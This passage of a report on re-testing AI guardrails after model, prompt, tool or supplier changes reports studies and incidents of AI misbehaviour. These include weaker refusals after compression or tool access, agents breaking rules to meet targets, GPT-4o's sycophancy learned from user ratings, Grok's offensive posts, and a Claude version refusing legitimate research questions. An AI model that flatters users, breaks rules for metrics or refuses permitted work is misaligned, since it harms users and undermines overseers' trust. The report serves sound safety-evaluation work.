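That shortcut can miss large drops in refusals of harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, on models of up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of them, text quality held up or improved while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of the ten were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. But none of the 22 copies in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points when it used 4 bits or more, as scored by the AI grader.

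*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine, which is closer to the pharmacy's case. Of the models compared at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost the least on a test of medical knowledge (1.7%), but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell the most (17.8%).

Compression can also make a model more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after, but the compressed model also refused harmless requests in a similar style more often. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into harmful answers in one of two tests, and Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either.

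To find out why, Kaya changed the weights at random by as much as the rounding had. On average, this had almost no effect. But scaling the real rounding error up or down shifted the models' behaviour roughly in proportion. The result therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between methods even at the same number of bits. This could explain why audits of compressed models disagree. It also means a firm can't rely on a test of somebody else's 4-bit copy.

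Individual answers don't reliably show whether compression damaged a model. Kaya's 8-bit copies had about the same overall rates as the originals, but the judged result changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. Testers should therefore compare the overall rates of the original and the compressed copy on the same large set of prompts.

A firm can also compress the cache, the model's temporary record of the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusal rates stayed within 5 points of the original at 8 and 4 bits. At 2 bits they collapsed in most models, for example from 72.8% to 13.4% in Gemma-2-9B.

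### New model versions

Replacing a model with its successor often changes refusal behaviour only slightly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that this behaviour differed more between model families than between generations of the same family. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless prompts refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful prompts stayed below 0.12%.

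Other updates have caused abrupt changes. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the others had answered. These were legitimate research questions, and the new version was no better at detecting harmful ones. A firm that skipped retesting because the first update seemed to change nothing would have missed the new refusals in version 4.7.

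Agents have had larger reversals. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new versions from nine model families in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule was a way to meet a performance target. The misconduct rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. It fell in five families, but each of those drops could be due to chance. The scenarios are artificial stress tests, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the versions can be compared fairly because each pair faced the same scenarios.

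A deployer can reduce the risk that a model update breaks a requirement by writing that requirement into the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out. After one minor GPT-4o update, the model became 14% less likely to mention customer support information unprompted. If the pharmacy's assistant suggests asking a pharmacist without an instruction in the system prompt, it may stop doing so after the next update.

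### Thresholds tuned to the old model

A probe reads a model's activations, so a model update changes the probe's inputs even if customers send the same messages. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the deployer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, which flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and the probe flags about 15% of harmless prompts. Because every score rises by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones equally well, and the area under its ROC curve does not change.

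Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen guardrail probes on 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed when the model changed. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one comparison, it fell by at least half, making the guardrail more permissive than intended. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team monitoring only that figure would have missed these shifts.

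A team that has kept its harmless test prompts can score them with the new model and reset the probe's threshold without labelling anything. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now misses still requires labelled harmful prompts.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) is stricter and recommends retraining safety classifiers at every model update. Its classifiers failed sharply after their numerical inputs drifted by 1% to 2%, but the researchers created this drift artificially. The real updates Shire and Kim studied mostly left the ranking intact, so it seems reasonable to reset the threshold first and retrain only if labelled tests show that the ranking has also worsened.

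There is less evidence on distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Shire and Kim cite work by Tsatsos, who moved probes from base models to distilled successors without adjusting the probes. The probes then flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The pharmacy's output filter reads text instead of activations, so it avoids this failure. But a new model may write longer or more informal answers than the ones the chain used to set the filter's threshold, which could change the filter's error rates.

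### New tools and longer conversations

A new feature can change the inputs a guardrail has to handle without changing the model. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. They ran each model with and without tools for zooming in, reading text, labelling objects and running code.

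Every model's rate of failing to refuse rose when it had the tools. The average rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, with the smallest increase in GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) and one of the largest in Kimi-K2.6 (30.6% to 41.0%). A zoom tool adds no dangerous ability, so few product teams would think to rerun refusal tests after adding one.

The researchers suspect that tool results make the model pay less attention to the original request. The model failed more often as it made more tool calls, even on requests it had refused without tools. What the tools returned hardly mattered, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one. Showing the model the request again just before it answered reduced failures by 7.6%, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

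The gap can be wider when the model acts through tools instead of answering in text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that some models refused requests in chat but carried them out when they could call a tool. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it.

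Longer conversations have less predictable effects. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less, and GPT-5's stayed high. GPT-4.1-nano also got much worse at harmless tasks, so its extra refusals may have had nothing to do with safety.

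### Grok's changed instructions

System prompts are easy to edit, and an edit takes effect for every user at once. In early July 2025, xAI changed its chatbot Grok's instructions to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

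xAI blamed a different change. In the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on the night of July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed. In either case, a test of the model alone would not have covered the text that the surrounding software added to it.

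Repairing the prompt did not prevent later faults, because the parts of a product can interact. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of a later fault in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt again. The question was harmless and the search tool worked as intended, but together they produced a fault because the web now contained reports of Grok's earlier failure.

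### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's sycophancy incident shows that an update can pass a full review and still make a product worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

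OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

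The update's scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. But the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just started using as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them.

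Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI withdrew the update fairly quickly. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI had kept that version ready to run.

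OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could now block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. For some updates, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

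## What triggers re-evaluation and what is tested again

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that no launch is small, but no firm can repeat every test after every edit to a system prompt. Firms therefore have to decide in advance which events require retesting and which tests to run after each one.

### Four kinds of trigger

Most triggers are changes to the system itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sorts these into changes to the model, the software around it, the safeguards, and the organisation that runs the system. Changes to safeguards include replacing a guardrail or moving a threshold. Organisational changes are easy to overlook. If the pharmacy chain halves the number of pharmacists who review flagged messages, it weakens a guardrail without changing the software.

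A system's use can also change while the system stays the same. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then starts using it for every job it advertises. Nobody has tested it on applicants for the other jobs.

A test result can be undermined even if the product hasn't changed, such as when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, testers develop better tools, or a similar product causes harm. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from the same model.

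The remaining trigger is the calendar. A test every six months can catch changes that nobody noticed or reported.

A firm can write much of its list of triggers on the day it approves a release. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. The pharmacy chain has already listed the assumptions behind each requirement in a similar way, for example that customers write in English. If any of these assumptions stops being true, the chain has to test again.

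### Rules for developers of leading models

OpenAI has two sets of rules on retesting, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties. Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to the most advanced models.

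| Rules | What starts a new assessment | Deadline | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | Before deployment | None for individual models |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk, such as further training, new uses or a serious incident | None stated | A decision every six months on whether to update the report |
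| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of one that poses significantly greater risks | At public release, or within 30 days of the finding for an internal model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| EU Code of Practice | The same grounds as in OpenAI's second framework, plus near misses, incidents with similar models, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests | Before a deliberate change reaches the market, otherwise within a reasonable time | An updated report every six months |

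Increased capability is the main trigger in the Preparedness Framework and in Anthropic's rules for analyses between reports. An update that makes a model flatter its users without making it more capable would probably not qualify under either. Anthropic promises to track noteworthy changes to the protections it has described and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. But it will generally report them in the next Risk Report, which could be months after a guardrail got weaker.

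The EU Code and OpenAI's second framework share three exceptions to the six-monthly update. A developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will be out in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The Code applies the first exception only if the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and access allow) are all unchanged. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities. Read literally, it would let OpenAI skip the update for a model whose refusals had weakened or that had gained new tools. If OpenAI noticed such a change, it could still lead to an update as a material change in risk.

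The second exception could also leave the rule with little effect, because a company that releases a stronger model every few weeks could nearly always say that the next one is less than a month away. Under the Code, each new model would still need a full assessment before release, so the gap mainly affects older models that customers still use.

### Substantial modification and changes approved in advance

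Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*). High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and many medical devices. The provider carries out the first conformity assessment before selling the system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements.

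A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example. A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the new system and takes on a provider's duties. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may count as substantial.

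These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm Cobalt, adds that a high-risk system already on the market by the date that applies to it will face the new requirements only if its design changes substantially afterwards, and that the amendment does not define "substantially". This gives firms a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a change would improve a guardrail.

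Regulators can avoid a new review for each update by approving a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider has specified and assessed the changes beforehand.

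Schnurr describes how an approved change to one AI system can disrupt others that use its output. In an imaginary hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes estimates for elderly patients more accurate. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems receive inputs that their vendors never tested. The ward alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it. A change plan should therefore list the systems that use the output and include a test of each.

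The pharmacy chain could adopt the same idea without a regulator. It might approve in advance any correction to a leaflet and any filter threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, provided a fixed set of tests still passes. Letting the assistant confirm orders would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

### Choosing the tests

Schnurr notes that EU guidance on product rules doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. The difficulty is knowing what is unaffected, since even a zoom tool can weaken refusals. A team can handle this by combining a narrow, expensive set of tests with a broad, cheap one:

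1. It writes down exactly what has changed, including anything a supplier has changed.
2. It goes through its requirements and marks each one whose test result the change could plausibly alter. It also checks the assumptions behind them.
3. It runs its regression suite, a standing collection of automatic tests that covers every requirement, including those it didn't mark.
4. For the marked requirements, it repeats the expensive tests, such as expert labelling. If a failure could do serious harm, it also commissions fresh red teaming.
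5. It releases the change to a few users first and keeps the old version ready.

The table applies this to the pharmacy assistant. Each row assumes that the chain runs the regression suite as well.

| Change or event | What the chain tests again | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected leaflet for one medicine | Questions about that medicine and those it interacts with | Red teaming and order tests |
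| An edited system prompt | A labelled sample of medicine questions, and red teaming if the edit concerns controlled medicines | Direct tests of the ordering software |
| A new model from the developer | All 3,000 medicine questions, the 20-person red-team test, the simulated conversations and the filter thresholds | Direct tests of the ordering software |
| A compressed copy of the misuse filter | The filter's original test, with both copies on the same cases, then a short red-team test of the whole system | Order tests |
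| Photo uploads | New cases with photos of labels and letters, some containing planted instructions, and red teaming with photos | Direct tests of the ordering software |
| Permission for the assistant to confirm small orders | Everything about orders, starting with a new requirement | Accuracy of medicine information |
| Launch in a second language | New questions written and labelled by pharmacists who speak it, and red teaming in that language | Direct tests of the ordering software |
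| A newly published jailbreak | The jailbreak and many variations of it, and the legitimate questions after any repair | Order tests, unless the jailbreak also affects tool use |
| Six months without a known change | A smaller red-team test and a check of every assumption | Tests whose assumptions all still hold |

In four of the nine rows, the chain can skip the direct tests of the ordering software, because a new model can't change their results. A guardrail that depends on the model's behaviour needs retesting whenever that behaviour might have changed.

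### Comparing the old version with the new one

Regression suites give the clearest answer when the old and new versions face the same cases. Suppose the chain runs both versions of its assistant on 2,000 cases and gets these invented results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 1,934 | 26 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 32 |

The old version fails 40 cases (2.0%) and the new one fails 58 (2.9%). If the chain treated these as results from two separate samples, the difference would be small enough to attribute to chance, because the chi-squared statistic is about 3.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

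McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the two versions differ, gives a clearer result:

χ² = (8 − 26)² / (8 + 26) = 324 / 34 ≈ 9.5

This is well above 3.84. If the versions were equally good, each of the 34 cases would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split this uneven would happen about three times in 1,000. The new version is almost certainly worse on cases like these, by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points.

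Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some results would change even if the chain compared the old version with itself. Those changes should split about evenly between new failures and new passes, which makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. Reworded cases are a bigger problem, because 26 failures on variations of three questions amount to only about three faults.

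A statistic below 3.84 does not show that an update is harmless. If 3 cases failed only under the old version and 9 only under the new, the statistic would be 3.0, but the true failure rate could still have risen by as much as 0.6 points. The chain should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept, say 0.5 points, and hold back any update that could plausibly exceed that limit. Here it would hold back the update even though the test found no significant difference.

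Somebody also has to read the 26 cases. The chain might release the update and repair it later if they are all refusals to discuss cough syrup, but it should not release the update if five of them give a wrong dose for a child, regardless of the statistic.

### Releasing to a few users and keeping a way back

Customers will ask questions that no test set contains, so the chain can first release the new version to a random 2% of them. At 50,000 medicine questions a week, that is 1,000 questions. If one answer in 500 contradicts a leaflet, there is about an 86% chance that at least one such answer will appear in the first week. For a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, the chance is only about 10%. The chain will find either fault only if pharmacists read the answers, since customers often can't tell that a dose is wrong. Customer ratings would be a poor substitute, as the GPT-4o update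 showed.

Schnurr points out that the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act has a separate, regulated route for testing high-risk systems in those conditions. A provider might therefore need to complete more paperwork than its engineers expect before trying a new version of hiring software on a few real applicants.

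Before the release starts, the chain should write down what would trigger a rollback, for example a single wrong dose for a child or two contradictions on dosage in a day. It also has to keep everything it would restore, including the old prompt and filter threshold, because nobody has tested the old model with the new ones. It should practise the rollback and run the regression suite on the result.

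Returning to the old version also brings back its faults. If the update blocked a jailbreak, that jailbreak works again, and the firm may need to switch off the affected feature until it has a version with neither problem.

### When a supplier changes the model

The pharmacy chain doesn't decide when its developer updates the model. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a retailer's hiring software, which significantly changes the accuracy of its predictions. The retailer changed nothing itself, but it ran its tests on a version of the software it no longer uses.

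The rules for AI developers give deployers little help in deciding when to re-evaluate a system or what to test again. Under the EU Code, developers send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary. Even the full report couldn't cover what a deployer adds to the model, such as a pharmacy's leaflets, prompts and ordering software.

A deployer's best protection is to rent a named version that the developer promises not to alter, and to switch to another only after running its own tests. The contract should specify how much notice the developer gives before retiring a version. If the chain needs four weeks to run all its tests, two weeks' notice would force it to choose between a model it hasn't finished testing and no assistant. The contract should also require notice of changes to the developer's filters, since a stricter filter can block the pharmacy's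 customers even if the model is the same.

The chain can run a small daily test to detect unannounced changes. Suppose it draws 200 cases a day from a large pool, normally sees a failure rate of 2%, and raises an alarm at ten failures. False alarms would occur about once every 130 days. If a change raised the failure rate to 6%, the alarm would sound on about three days out of four. A much smaller change could go unnoticed for weeks, so the chain would still need the six-monthly test.

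### Turning incidents into test cases

Every failure in use is a case that earlier tests missed. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI investigates the root cause of a safety incident, takes steps to address it, and writes a retrospective "if needed". The EU Code requires more detail for serious incidents, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard failures. It also covers near misses, which are valuable because they are usually much more common than serious incidents and nobody has been hurt.

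The chain must be able to reproduce an incident before turning it into a useful test. An engineer needs the customer's message, along with the model version, system prompt, retrieved leaflets and filter scores from the time of the incident. If the chain logs only the conversation, it may never find out which part of the system failed.

Suppose the assistant told a customer to double a missed dose of a heart medicine. Engineers remove anything that could identify the customer and turn the conversation into a test. They check that the test fails on the version that caused the incident, because a test that passes there does not capture the fault. They then write variations with other medicines, misspellings and ways of asking. They give half to the team making the repair and keep the rest to check whether the repair fixed the fault or only the examples the team saw. They also add similar questions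 that the assistant should answer, because the easiest repair is to make it refuse all questions about missed doses.

The Hugging Face break-in similarly led to OpenAI's honeypot tests of Astra. Developers can also use attacks to improve filters. The plans Anthropic published in 2024 for its strongest safeguards, which still appear on one of its pages (Anthropic, 2026), included rapidly retraining and retesting classifiers whenever someone discovered a new kind of jailbreak.

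A test suite that only grows will become slow and full of tests for old faults. Teams can retire near-duplicates, but they should keep at least one case from every serious incident because faults do recur.

### Keeping up with frequent releases

Developers object that they release updates too often to retest everything, and the pharmacy chain's figures support them. Its red-team test takes 160 hours of testers' time, and labelling takes another 200 if two pharmacists each spend two minutes on each of 3,000 answers. Repeating both for every weekly prompt edit would occupy about nine people full time.

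Deadlines can also make tests worse. According to its version history, Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register on a draft of the EU Code, objects that six-monthly reporting takes safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents. It recommends updates only when a model's risk profile changes substantially.

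That recommendation works only if somebody notices the shift. A model's refusals can weaken without customers seeing any loss of quality, so a firm that waits for evidence of a change before retesting may wait a long time. The stronger reply to the objection is that no rule described here requires a full retest each time. The EU Code lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. OpenAI runs automated capability tests before each deployment that its Preparedness Framework covers. It periodically checks whether those tests are still accurate through "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

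Quick tests at every release can miss small losses that add up. An update that raises the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points adds only six failures in 2,000 cases, which will often look like chance, but ten such updates add 60. The chain should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed the full set of tests. It can also save up minor changes and test them together, as long as it tests the combination that customers will get.

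If even this is too much work, the chain could release less often, for example by editing the prompt monthly instead of weekly.

### Copies of a model that was already safe enough

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a distilled, fine-tuned or quantised version of a model that OpenAI has already found to be below the High threshold. The exception is a version that OpenAI has reason to believe is significantly more capable.

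For compressed copies, this is reasonable within the framework's limits. The framework covers only severe harm. OpenAI judged the original model acceptable because it lacked the capability to contribute to such harm, so the judgement didn't depend on the model's refusals. A 4-bit copy may refuse less, but rounding its weights is unlikely to give it a dangerous skill. A distilled copy is also usually weaker than the model it imitates.

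Fine-tuning is harder to exempt from re-evaluation, because people often do it to add ability. The *Deep Ignorance* models learned some of their missing biology that way, and a model just below the High threshold might cross it after training on the right data. OpenAI's exception covers this case, but somebody has to check the model before there can be any reason to believe it has gained ability. A short capability test of each fine-tuned copy would take little effort.

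The shortcut also now applies to fewer models. OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, when it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks without safeguards. Astra has since reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A compressed copy of Astra would depend on its guardrails for safety, so a loss of refusals would directly make it less safe.

The presumption is unreliable for harms outside the framework's narrow definition, because fine-tuning and compression can both weaken refusals. A copy with weaker refusals might be unable to help with a weapon but still encourage a distressed customer to take an overdose. OpenAI doesn't claim that its rule covers such harms, but a deployer could easily misapply it to them.

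The EU Code has a more careful version in its exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. The smaller models must not score materially higher than the largest on capability tests, and they must have no known differences in behaviour or protections that would foreseeably raise the risk materially.

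The word "known" leaves a gap. The exception requires a quick test of capabilities but not of refusals, so a developer that never measures a copy's refusals won't know if they have weakened. Several research teams have found such losses in compressed and fine-tuned models, so it would be hard to call them unforeseeable. A developer with a regression suite can run it on every copy in an afternoon, and requiring this seems a fair condition for skipping the rest of the re-evaluation.
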